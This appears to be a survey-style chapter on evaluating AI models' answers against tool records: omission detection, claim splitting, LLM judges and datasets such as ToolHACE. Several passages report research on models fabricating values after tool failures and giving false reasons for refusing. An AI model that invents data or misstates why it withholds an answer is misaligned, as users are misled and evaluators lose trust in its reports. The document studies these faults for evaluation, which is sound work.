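GPT-4o's marks still need checking, especially the partial ones. On the same edited lists, GPT-4o marked 27.2% of items as fully conveyed and 18.7% as partly conveyed, whereas the assessors marked 35.6% and 6.6%. Partial matches count as zero, so GPT-4o's marks produce lower scores than the assessors' marks do. It is hard to tell how much of this disagreement comes from GPT-4o's errors, because only one assessor marked each question and Pradeep and colleagues couldn't measure how often two assessors would have disagreed.

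### Three ways to compare an answer with its source

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, tested three ways of finding relevant facts in the source texts that an answer leaves out. All three sort the relevant facts into covered and missing, and the score is the fraction that the answer covers.

Their entailment method has a language model break the answer and the source into short, self-contained statements. The model then discards source statements irrelevant to the question and checks which of the remaining statements entail which others. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The answer covers a source statement if something in the answer entails it, directly or through a chain of other statements. In the portfolio case, the tool record contains the statement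 "The account holds $35,000 of one company's shares." Nothing in the reply entails it, so the method would list it as missing.

This requires the model to make many comparisons, 2*mn* + *n*(*n* − 1) for an answer with *m* statements and a source with *n*. The portfolio reply has three statements and the tool record has about seven, which means 84 comparisons. An answer with twenty statements and a source with a hundred would require 13,900. The model also compares each pair of statements without the surrounding text, so it can misread them.

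In the question-and-answer method, the model writes questions about the facts in both texts, answers them separately from each text, and compares the answers. For example, the answer to "How much of the account is in a single company's shares?" might be $35,000 in the tool record but missing from the reply. This method needs fewer comparisons because the model only compares answers to the same question. The model also has more context when it answers.

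The end-to-end method uses a single prompt. The model receives the user's question, the source and the answer, and lists the covered and missing facts directly.

Dejl and colleagues tried each method with five open-weight models on two sets of contradictory texts. One set has pairs of Wikipedia passages that contradict each other, along with answers that people had labeled according to whether they used both passages, one or neither. The other has synthetic texts, some based on a true fact and some on a false replacement. The researchers then measured how often the methods' scores were consistent with what they knew about each answer:

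| Method | Best average result | Variation across the five models (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Worse than the other two methods | Not stated |
| Question and answer | 0.81 | 0.009 |
| End-to-end | 0.85 | 0.044 |

The end-to-end method did best on the short Wikipedia passages. On the longer synthetic texts, irrelevant details seemed to interfere with it, and the question-and-answer method did significantly better with three of the five models. The question-and-answer method also depends less on the choice of model, so it is the safer option for a long tool record.

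Scores from different methods aren't interchangeable. Dejl and colleagues scored answers to 500 Reddit questions with the best versions of the question-and-answer method and the end-to-end method. Answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, averaged 0.71 with the first and 0.83 with the second. The researchers think the question-and-answer method gives lower scores because it splits the source into more facts. An evaluator who reads that an answer covers 80% of the facts therefore needs to know how the facts were counted.

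All three methods check only the source for information the reply omits. For the portfolio, they could show that the reply omits C, which is in the tool record. They would probably miss D and E, which no tool returned, so those have to come from the evaluator's own list.

### Why LLM judges miss omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that a simpler method works badly in a test on notes of medical consultations. The method is to give an LLM judge the source and the answer and ask whether anything important is missing.

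They build on *AbsenceBench* (2025), in which Fu and colleagues gave language models an original document and an edited copy. As Fox and colleagues summarize it, the models found inserted text with an F1 score between 86.2% and 99.5%, depending on the subject. F1 combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its reports that are right. Performance dropped by an average of 56.9% on deleted text.

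Fu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism by which language models draw on relevant parts of a text. Each stretch of text has "keys" that the model uses to find it, but a deleted sentence has none. When Fu and colleagues put placeholders where the deleted text had been, the models recovered much of the lost performance. An evaluator can't do that without already knowing where the gap is.

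Fox and colleagues set a task closer to judging an assistant's answer, in which a judge had to compare a written note of a consultation with the transcript. They couldn't use doctors' notes as an answer key because all 98 reference notes they audited differed materially from the corresponding transcripts. Instead, they built a key by extracting facts from the transcripts, and used it to correct the reference notes.

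They then made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. In 298 pairs the copy lacks a fact, and in 202 it has an added or altered one. Removing a fact completely was difficult because medical notes repeat information. When the researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

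Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, which differed in whether they checked faithfulness alone or completeness as well, whether they gave a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they judged once or eight times with the results combined. The researchers measured paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.50. The eight judges got 0.79–0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission.

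In practice the evaluator has only one note or answer, and no clean version to compare it with. The two judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones. The judges that gave scores flagged few notes of either kind. The best of them flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

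These results come mostly from one GPT-family model, which Fox and colleagues ran without extended reasoning. They repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was better at judging single notes. Its completeness score caught about 20% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms. Gemini was still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, with paired discrimination of 0.68 for omissions and 0.96 for added or altered facts.

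People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions, and about the same share of the factual errors. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried three obvious ways to help the judge detect omissions. Telling it to check completeness as well as faithfulness raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average. Asking for a score instead of a verdict helped about as much, and asking eight times helped less. All three changes together raised discrimination from 0.50 to 0.63.

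They also edited the prompt of a judge that their company already used. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors." Deleting the parts that excluded omissions didn't help. Adding an instruction to report serious omissions raised paired discrimination on omissions to 0.56, still below the 0.89 that the original prompt reached on added or altered facts.

Then they used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One rewritten prompt gained 0.052 on the consultations that GEPA used to choose between versions, but scored 0.023 lower than the original on new ones. Another improved by only 0.004 on new consultations. An evaluator who tunes a judge's prompt on a few dozen answers could easily mistake a gain on those answers for a real improvement.

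Letting the judge reason at length helped with omissions, raising paired discrimination on one prompt from 0.57 to 0.67. But it seemed to help even more with added and altered facts, so the gap between them and omissions grew.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with many questions of the form "Is this fact in the note?" worked. An omitted fact is still in the transcript, so a judge that starts from the transcript can look for that fact in the note.

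Fox and colleagues checked notes for omissions in two ways. The first is a pipeline of several model calls. One model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance. A judge then decides whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The second method uses a single prompt written by an earlier GEPA run. With this prompt, the judge lists the transcript's facts and then checks the note for each one. This method performed poorly at first but became useful once the judge had room to reason.

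| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged | Cost per note | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 | A score below 10 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |

Most of the improvement came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. On a smaller set of notes that no GEPA run had used, a judge that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination of 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a verdict on each fact, reached 0.79. An evaluator who pastes the portfolio list into a prompt and asks for a completeness score from 0 to 10 would therefore lose most of the benefit.

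Averaging the verdicts also discards information. One missing fact out of about 38 barely changes the percentage of listed facts covered, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues set a cutoff on this percentage that wrongly flagged 2.1% of clean notes and caught 7.6% of the omissions. Using the same verdicts, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions with the same rate of false alarms.

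The coverage formulas have the same problem when the list is long. On the portfolio list, leaving out C lowers a reply's vital coverage by 0.20. On a list of 38 vital items, it would lower coverage by 0.03, and a reply that left out the shares but conveyed everything else would score 0.97. It makes sense to treat a reply that omits any vital item as a failure, whatever its coverage score.

Both methods still miss most omissions, so a flag is worth acting on, but the absence of one is weak evidence that an answer is complete. Suppose that half of all answers leave out something important and that the single prompt performs as it did on these notes. If it flags an answer, there is an 86% chance that something important is missing. If it doesn't, the chance is still 40%, down from 50% before the check. For the pipeline, the figures are 90% and 44%.

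Both methods did worst when the note repeated the fact elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the doctor's reasoning. The single prompt flagged 4 of the 57 notes like this, and the pipeline flagged none. A reader who checks only the examination section of such a note will miss the finding, though the note is arguably close to complete.

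The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented facts, since adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any true ones. Its paired discrimination on added and altered facts was 0.66, well below that of all eight original judges. It needs a separate check on the claims the answer makes.

### How far to trust these results

The planted errors are tidier than real ones, but Fox and colleagues also ran both methods on 261 notes written by commercial products. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission and 44.2% of those in which earlier reviewers had found nothing wrong. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed. With a new cutoff, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. Anyone using this method on financial answers would need to reset the cutoff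 using financial answers that people had checked.

Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, because they designed the pipeline and work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools. The doctor who checked the results is the lead author, although he compared the verdicts without knowing which method had produced each one. He agreed with the pipeline in all ten disagreements that he reviewed. A clinician from outside the team checked only the scale for grading importance. In their favor, they published the 500 pairs, the judges' verdicts on them and the prompts, and they report that the cheaper prompt caught more omissions than their pipeline.

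*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that LLM judges are bad at assessing completeness. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University tested three models as judges of chatbots' answers to patients' questions, using three kinds of rubric: a three-point scale, a more detailed five-point scale, and a checklist specific to each question. They used AUC to measure how well the judges separated incomplete answers from complete ones. AUC is the probability that a judge rates a random incomplete answer below a random complete one. As with paired discrimination, 0.50 is no better than guessing.

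The judges' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, doctors would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt often made the judges flag more answers as incomplete, but generally didn't make them much better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Even when a judge and a doctor agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the doctor flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged missing warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia.

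DeLucia and colleagues didn't test added or altered facts, so their study doesn't fully replicate Fox and colleagues' result. Fox and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies that compared omissions with additions or alterations. In *Judging is not enumerating*, Wenhui Chen and colleagues found that models reviewing answer keys caught inserted items six to seven times as often as omitted ones. Dahlberg and colleagues found that a judge of clinical notes responded about half as strongly to deletions as to modifications. Hussain and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a study of mental-health chatbots, which Fox and colleagues attribute to a different task and measure.

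There is less independent evidence that checking items one at a time helps than there is for the problem it is meant to fix. DeLucia and colleagues' checklist judge also worked this way, and on one of their two datasets its AUC was only 0.50–0.51. A model had written the checklists for that dataset, using similar questions as examples, and the judge had no transcript to draw facts from. On the other dataset, doctors had written the checklists and the AUC was 0.85–0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues discount that result because a model had used the same checklists to decide which answers counted as complete. Checking items one at a time seems to help only if the list contains the right items.

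### A judge without the tool record

Some completeness judges aren't given any source. Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, offers an evaluator that compares an answer with the judging model's existing knowledge of the topic. Splunk acknowledges in its documentation that the evaluator can't notice a missing fact if that fact lies outside general public knowledge. The same page also says the evaluator measures how well an answer covers the details in its source documents, which is hard to reconcile with relying on the model's existing knowledge.

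In Splunk's example, one answer to a question about the discovery of penicillin scores 75% for completeness and a better one scores 100%. The approach makes sense there because language models have learned the history of penicillin well from public text, but they have not learned from it that this user has $35,000 in one company's shares.

A more capable judge wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a second user has the same bond and cash funds, but her other $35,000 is in a fund that owns shares in thousands of companies. Her account also had a volatility of 7% over the past year. She asks the same question and gets an identical reply. The reply leaves out the first user's large holding in a single company, but the second user has no such holding.

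A judge that has only the question and the reply receives identical text in both cases. If it reports a missing single-company holding with probability *p*, it is right about the first user with probability *p* and about the second with probability 1 − *p*, so its average accuracy is ½ for any *p*.

Such a judge can still flag a possible omission. "Most of it is in bonds and cash" implies that some of the money is somewhere else, and a good judge could point out that the reply omits where. It may also have learned that large single-company holdings are a common source of risk. Someone with access to the account would then have to check where the rest of the money is.

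With the tool record, the judge can check the point directly. The evaluator can ask, "Does the reply convey that 35% of the money is in one company's shares? If so, quote the words." The reply contains no such words, so the judge should mark C as missing.

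## Comparing the answer's claims with the tool record

The original portfolio reply gets coverage credit for its verdict on risk whether or not the data support that verdict. To check whether they do, the evaluator splits the reply into claims, finds the fields in the tool record that bear on each claim, compares the claim with those fields, and labels it. For now, we assume that she has the whole record and that its data are accurate, since failed calls and missing records need separate treatment.

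### Splitting the reply into claims

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about one thing or about a relationship between things. Nobody should be able to break it down further without losing meaning. It should also be verifiable, contain enough information to avoid ambiguity, and make sense without the sentences around it. "Its volatility over the past year was 7%" fails the last of these requirements because of "its," so the evaluator puts the noun back in. The portfolio reply then gives three claims:

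1. The portfolio is low-risk.
2. The portfolio's volatility over the past year was 7%.
3. Most of the money in the portfolio is in bonds and cash.

Greetings, questions and offers of help can contain claims, even though they aren't claims themselves. For example, the first half of the question "Since your bond fund can't lose money, would you like to add to it?" is a checkable claim.

### Comparing each claim with the data

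A claim can go wrong on the entity it describes, the value, the unit, the date or the direction. Here is what the portfolio's tool record contains on each point, with an invented claim that would fail:

| Point to compare | In the tool record | A claim that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | One linked account | "All your savings together had a volatility of 7%" |
| Value | 7% | "Volatility was 17%" |
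| Unit | Percent per year | "Your returns swing by about 7% a month" |
| Date | The past year | "Volatility has been 7% since you opened the account" |
| Direction | $65,000 in bonds and cash, $35,000 in shares | "You have more in shares than in bonds and cash" |

The evaluator labels a claim "supported" if it agrees with the record on every point that applies, "contradicted" if some field conflicts with it, and "not in the record" if no field settles it. A single reply can contain all three kinds of claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace evidence through an assistant's work, describes replies in which one claim has support, another goes beyond its source, and a third contradicts a tool's output.

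Claim 2 matches the volatility field. To check claim 3, the evaluator has to add the two funds to get $65,000 of the $100,000. Neither the word "most" nor the figure 65% appears in the record, so a program that only searched for matching text would reject a claim that follows from the data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls such string matching insufficient because assistants paraphrase, summarize and combine evidence.

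The record contains no risk rating, so claim 1 is not in it. The section "From retrieved figures to a verdict such as 'low-risk'" covers whether the claim still follows from the figures.

These labels take "your portfolio" to mean the linked account. A very strict evaluator would fail both figures on the entity.

Some researchers have the assistant supply the links itself. In *TRACER* (2026), the assistant attaches to each sentence the tool it relied on, the call number, the source text, and how the sentence relates to that text, for example as a quotation or a compression. An LLM judge then checks that the call happened, that the source text came from it, and that the stated relationship is reasonable. In the portfolio reply, the second sentence could cite both calls, but the first could only cite text that doesn't contain the verdict.

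### The support share

The labels give a simple score:

*Support share = supported claims ÷ checkable claims*

If the verdict "low-risk" counts as a claim, the portfolio reply scores 2/3, or 0.67. Some evaluators would exclude the verdict as advice or opinion, arguing that no field could confirm it. The reply would then score 2/2 even though nobody has checked its main statement, so it is safer to count the verdict, or at least to report it next to the score as an unchecked claim.

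The answer "Volatility over the past year was 7%" has a support share of 1/1, although it includes only one of the five vital items. A reply that asks when the user needs the money and makes no claims has an undefined support share, because the formula would divide by zero.

The share also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. These are the results of five ways of splitting the same two sentences, with the verdict counted:

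| How the evaluator splits the reply | Claims | Supported | Support share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Into sentences | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Into the three claims above | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Into smaller facts | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Into the three claims, then at the "and" in "bonds and cash" | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

The smaller facts are that the portfolio is low-risk, that its volatility was 7%, that this figure covers the past year, that the portfolio includes bonds, that it includes cash, and that bonds and cash together make up more than half of it. All but the first have support. The verdict that the portfolio is low-risk is still unsupported, although it is now counted alongside more supported facts.

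The last row shows how a split can create errors. "Most of the money is in bonds" and "most of the money is in cash" are both false, since the shares are 40% and 25%, but the assistant made neither claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) recommends discarding any piece that the original claim doesn't support, which would remove both. Among the splits that pass this filter, it favors methods that produce many small claims and cover the whole text, because their scores are more trustworthy.

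A claim can be split too finely. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) examines a scheme that forces every claim into six slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and finds that it breaks short claims into pieces too vague to check. Letting the number of pieces depend on the claim avoids this. The paper also tests a second pass in which the checker sees each piece again together with the full claim, so that a piece such as "the portfolio includes cash" keeps its context.

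Evaluators can also combine the results for a claim's atomic facts into one verdict. *DecMetrics* (2025) counts a claim as supported only if all its atomic facts are. This rule stops a long claim from earning credit for its easy parts, but it also makes the whole claim count as unsupported if the checker can't verify one unimportant detail. The fact-checking systems in that paper did slightly worse when they split claims and applied this rule than when they checked claims whole.

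An assistant can raise its share of supported claims by adding more of them, without correcting the unsupported ones. If the portfolio reply also stated the dollar amounts in the bond and cash funds, four of its five claims would be supported, for a score of 0.80. As with coverage, the score is most useful with a list of the unsupported claims.

### Why matching numbers is not enough

Suppose a user asks whether she has gone over her credit limit. The tool returns a balance of $5,200 and a limit of $5,000, and the assistant replies, "Your balance of $5,200 is below your $5,000 limit." The reply takes both numbers from the record and labels them correctly, but it answers her question wrongly. To catch the error, the evaluator has to compare the two numbers. Since 5,200 is greater than 5,000, the record contradicts "below."

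LLM judges sometimes make mistakes when comparing a claim with a source. *CLAIMGATE* (2026) describes a system that checks spoken legal and clinical claims against retrieved passages. In three of its five serious legal errors, the system found the right rule but compared it wrongly with the claim. It labeled "the speed limit in a Texas alley is 30" as supported while quoting a passage that sets the limit at 15 miles per hour. In live sessions, it twice checked a claim of 70 kilometers per hour against a limit of 70 miles per hour, and labeled the claim contradicted one time and supported the other. According to the paper, a few lines of code comparing the numbers would have caught the alley error.

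Code works well for this comparison when the data come in named fields. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools extracts facts such as counts, prices and dates from each output, following fixed rules for each tool. If the assistant then claims that a tool returned five results when the stored count is three, code can detect the mismatch without relying on a model. Another option is to keep the language model out of the comparison. In *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that answers questions about air quality and other indoor conditions on a university campus. A deterministic procedure, which always gives the same result for the same readings, assesses the conditions, and the language model handles the conversation.

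An answer can also give a number that appears in the source but measures something else. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when assistants answer questions from company filings. When they asked how many shares of the video-game publisher Take-Two Interactive the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number is in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group, which held 2,854,645 shares in total.

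Zhu and colleagues gave each numerical claim separate verdicts on its value and its binding. The value check asks whether the digits and arithmetic match the cited source. The binding check asks whether the number refers to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim gives it. Three assistants answered 540 questions by searching a fixed set of 2,163 documents:

| Assistant | Claims with the right value | Claims with the right binding | Share of failing claims with the right value but the wrong binding |
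|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 68% |

The assistants rarely miscopied a number, so checking values missed most of their errors. For questions about a whole group's holdings, about 91% of claims passed the value check, but fewer than half passed the binding check. Zhu and colleagues don't rank the assistants, partly because some declined to answer a larger share of the questions than others.

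The last column depends somewhat on definitions. Zhu and colleagues count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding error. Without those cases, the shares fall to 72%, 62% and 54%. Their value check also ignores scale, so when Claude reported a $542 balance at JPMorgan as "$0.54 million," the claim passed the value check but failed the unit check.

The value check also ignores the sign of a change. Of 350 claims that passed it and gave a direction of change, 20 had the direction wrong. The binding check rejected all 20, but Zhu and colleagues warn that a change of the right size in the wrong direction could pass both checks. An evaluator should therefore compare direction separately.

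An automatic checker's verdicts also need to be checked. When Zhu and colleagues fixed faults in their own scoring program, Claude's pass rate on binding rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although its answers hadn't changed. Based on a financial analyst's review of a sample of the final verdicts, the program's estimated false-fail rate on binding was still about 20% and its false-pass rate about 5%.

The same error is easy to make with the portfolio. An assistant might write "You have $40,000 in one company's shares" when the $40,000 in the record is the amount in the bond fund.

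### ToolHACE

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, built a large collection of tool-based answers with labeled errors. All of the errors arise after the tool has returned its data, when the assistant writes its reply. The dataset has 48,741 examples in five classes:

| Class | What the answer does | Portfolio example | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows the tool output and fully addresses the question | (none needed) | 21,587 |
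| Answer mismatch | Contradicts a value in the output | "Volatility was 17%" | 4,898 |
| Overgeneration | Adds content that the output doesn't support | "The bond fund holds only government bonds" | 9,827 |
| Missing tool | Refers to an action that no available tool can perform | "I can sell the shares for you" | 6,452 |
| Undergeneration | Omits information that the question required | Leaves out the shares | 5,977 |

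The first three error classes concern claims and offers in the reply. Undergeneration means the same thing as omission. Each example has only one label, which doesn't suit the portfolio example well, because the reply omits the shares and may also overreach with "low-risk."

Ivanov and colleagues started from ToolACE, an existing set of 11,300 tool-using conversations. Where a conversation stopped right after the tool call, a language model wrote the missing output and answer. They then produced most of the errors by making one controlled edit to a correct example. For a mismatch, they often left the answer alone and changed the data. In one case the assistant had converted a color code to red 184, green 147 and blue 115, and the edited output listed 95, 72 and 54 instead. Deleting fields from the output left some of an answer's values without support. Other edits added an offer to use a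 tool that didn't exist, or had a model write an answer that dropped something relevant. (One passage of the paper describes this last edit as adding a sentence, but the definition of the class and the prompt both call for leaving something out.)

Three LLM judges reviewed the raw test examples, and Ivanov and colleagues kept the 11,606 whose labels at least two judges accepted. Ten people then checked 50 examples each. They agreed with the dataset's label on 97% of correct answers, 97% of omissions, 96% of mismatches, 93% of overgeneration examples and 90% of missing-tool examples. Some disagreements over omissions came from replies that confirmed an action without repeating its settings. Reasonable people could disagree about whether such a reply is complete.

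A detector can still spot some edited examples from the wording or length of the answer, without reading the data. At this stage, 99.0% of the missing-tool examples ended with an offer beginning "Would you like." Answers with added content also tended to be long, and those with omissions short. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the offers and put similar ones into correct examples. They also created matched examples that kept the same answer but changed the data to make it correct, so a detector that looks only at the answer can't tell the two apart.

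The researchers tested detectors on two tasks, marking the exact words that were wrong and recognizing answers with omissions. An omission has no words to mark. The scores are F1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Detector | Marking the wrong words | Recognizing omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 65.79 | 57.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, instructions only | 65.51 | 37.79 |
| Kimi 2.6, instructions only | 67.84 | 58.13 |
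| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on RAGTruth | 44.28 | 12.67 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained on ToolHACE | 76.12 | 90.12 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 78.95 | 93.26 |

RAGTruth is a collection of labeled errors in answers based on retrieved documents. The Qwen models are tiny by current standards, but after training on ToolHACE they beat much larger models that were given only instructions.

The paper's text and table conflict on how well models detect omissions. According to the text, detection "remains weak, including for the strongest in-domain Qwen models," meaning those trained on ToolHACE. In the table, these models score 90.12 and 93.26. The only very low score for a ToolHACE-trained model is 0.84, in a row marked "RU test," which may be a Russian version of the test. The text and table also differ in smaller ways. The best score for marking wrong words is 79.28 in the text but 78.95 in the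 table. According to the text, adding worked examples to the prompt sharply reduced the large models' scores, but the changes in the table are less than two points.

Judging by the table, the trained detectors are very good at recognizing omissions in this dataset. It is much less clear whether they would recognize omissions elsewhere, because their training and test examples came from the same process, and models trained on other error collections scored only 7 to 41 on the same omissions. Fox and colleagues' results with medical notes are another reason for caution.

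Ivanov and colleagues also looked at errors that nobody had planted. They had four small open models answer 2,500 of the ToolACE questions from the tool outputs, which gave 9,163 usable replies. LLM judges found errors in 2,155 of them, or about 24%:

| Error | Share of the flawed replies |
|---|---|
| Undergeneration | 32.7% |
| Overgeneration | 29.8% |
| Missing tool | 23.3% |
| Answer mismatch | 14.2% |

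Omissions were the most common type of error, and contradicted values, which are the easiest to catch by comparing fields, were the least common. An evaluator who only checks the reply's numbers against the tool record would probably miss most errors.

The exact shares are less certain. The judges' prompt defined an omission as leaving out information from the tool output. It didn't specify that the question had to require that information, so the judges may have flagged some harmless omissions. The prompt's definition of a missing-tool error also covered ungrounded facts, which makes that class hard to separate from overgeneration. The judges saw only the first 2,500 characters of each tool output, so they could have mistaken a fact from further down for an invention. Larger models may also make a different mix of errors.

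### Agent GPA

Ivanov and colleagues' detectors examine the final reply. The GPA (goal, plan, action) framework in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also checks the steps that led to it. The framework, developed mainly at the data company Snowflake, uses a separate LLM judge for each aspect of an assistant's work, such as plan quality or efficiency.

The Logical Consistency judge does most of the evidence tracing. It reads the record of a run and scores the run from 0 to 3, giving a 3 only if each statement is "directly supported by and traceable to previous data, instructions, or content." In one example from the judge's prompt, an assistant was supposed to look up a statistic about women in computer science. Instead, it recalled that their share had fallen from 37% to 24% over three decades and answered "30 years" without searching, so nothing in the record supports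 the answer, though it may be right.

Jia and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human scores on 117 recorded runs of a research assistant, using about half to develop the judges and half to test them. With the two middle scores merged, the judge and the human gave the same score on 79.3% of the development runs and 88.1% of the test runs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 on the development runs and 0.52 on the test runs. Kappa can fall while raw agreement rises if most runs deserve the same score, because agreement by chance is then more likely. On 17 runs of Snowflake's own data assistant, raw agreement was 76.5%.

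The judge is better at catching serious errors than small ones. Human annotators had found 140 errors of the kind it checks for in the test runs, and it caught 82.9% of them. It caught 94.8% of the high-impact errors and 58.8% of the low-impact ones. It also identified the correct step for 72.1% of the errors.

The judge's instructions greatly affected how many errors it caught. It caught 57.9% with a generic prompt and 83.6% with one that Jia and colleagues had tailored to the assistant. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting program that helped little with Fox and colleagues' omissions, raised this to 88.8%. A second LLM judge did the marking for all three figures. The rewritten prompt instructs the judge to trace every claim to an observation, a tool output or earlier context, and to be suspicious of phrases like "we know that" when no earlier step established the fact.

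A second judge, Tool Calling, checks whether the assistant called its tools correctly and read their outputs faithfully. It caught 96.9% of the errors assigned to it in the test runs but identified the right step for only 40.6%. Its scores matched the human's on 72.5% of those runs.

Both judges measure more than whether the data support the claims. Logical Consistency also penalizes an assistant for ignoring its instructions, and another example in its prompt is a plan that lacks the required closing marker. A run could therefore score below 3 even if the data support every claim in the final reply. The score applies to the whole run, so an evaluator of the portfolio reply would still need the judge's written explanation to learn that "low-risk" was the unsourced claim.

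## When the tool fails or its record cannot be checked

So far the evaluator has had the whole tool record and has taken its data as accurate. But the tool may return nothing usable, the evaluator may have no access to the record, the data may have changed since the assistant read them, the tool may have been wrong, or the data may be too private to share. The evaluator can still conclude something in each case, but much more in some than in others.

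### When the tool returns nothing usable

Suppose the volatility tool had returned the status "ok" with an empty value, and the assistant had written "7%" anyway. The evaluator could confidently mark that claim as unsupported, because the record shows the assistant had no figure to report. If the assistant had instead written, "I could read your holdings, but the volatility tool returned no figure," the record would support the whole sentence. The reply would still lack item B, the volatility, but the assistant could hardly have included it.

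Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested how often a model invents an answer when its tool fails. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, inventory and medical results. Each question asks for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. The researchers forced the model to call the tool, which always failed in one of eight ways and returned the same result on every retry.

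An LLM judge then gave each response one of four labels. If the volatility tool had returned the garbled value "#Zx!!", the labels would apply like this:

| Label | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | "The volatility figure came back unreadable, so I can't tell you what it is." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I'm not allowed to look up volatility." |
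| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "Volatility seems to be #Zx!!, but that may be an error." |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "Volatility was 7%," or "Volatility was #Zx!!" |

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Recognizing an unfaithful refusal requires information about what the tool can do, so the researchers gave the judge the tool's description. For 336 of the questions, the requested value lay outside the tool's described purpose, so an assistant that refuses because the tool doesn't cover the question is telling the truth. The main analysis therefore uses only the other 688 questions. On the excluded questions, a judge without the tool's description tends to mistake true refusals for false ones. A human annotator reviewed ten refusals of these questions that the judge had labeled unfaithful and agreed with none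 of the labels.

The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. It gave 97 dishonest responses to the 688 questions, or 14.10%, and all but one were fabrications. Nearly everything depended on whether the tool's output included an error status:

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
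| A corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The 45.3% fabrication rate probably overstates the danger to users, because the published rates combine invented answers with unusable content repeated as if it were the answer. A user who reads that her volatility is "[REDACTED]" can see that something went wrong. She would believe an invented 7%, and she might believe an outdated value, since it looks like any other number.

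The model almost never gave a value with a warning. Sethi and colleagues found one hedged answer in 5,111 responses across all conditions.

Changing the prompt changed the rate of dishonest responses but didn't eliminate them. With no instruction about tool output, the rate was 10.17%. With the standard prompts from three frameworks, which are software kits for building assistants, it was 12.06% for smolagents, 13.41% for LlamaIndex and 24.67% for CrewAI. The last two figures come from a simpler procedure and aren't strictly comparable with the rest. The researchers read the prompts from nine frameworks, and none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

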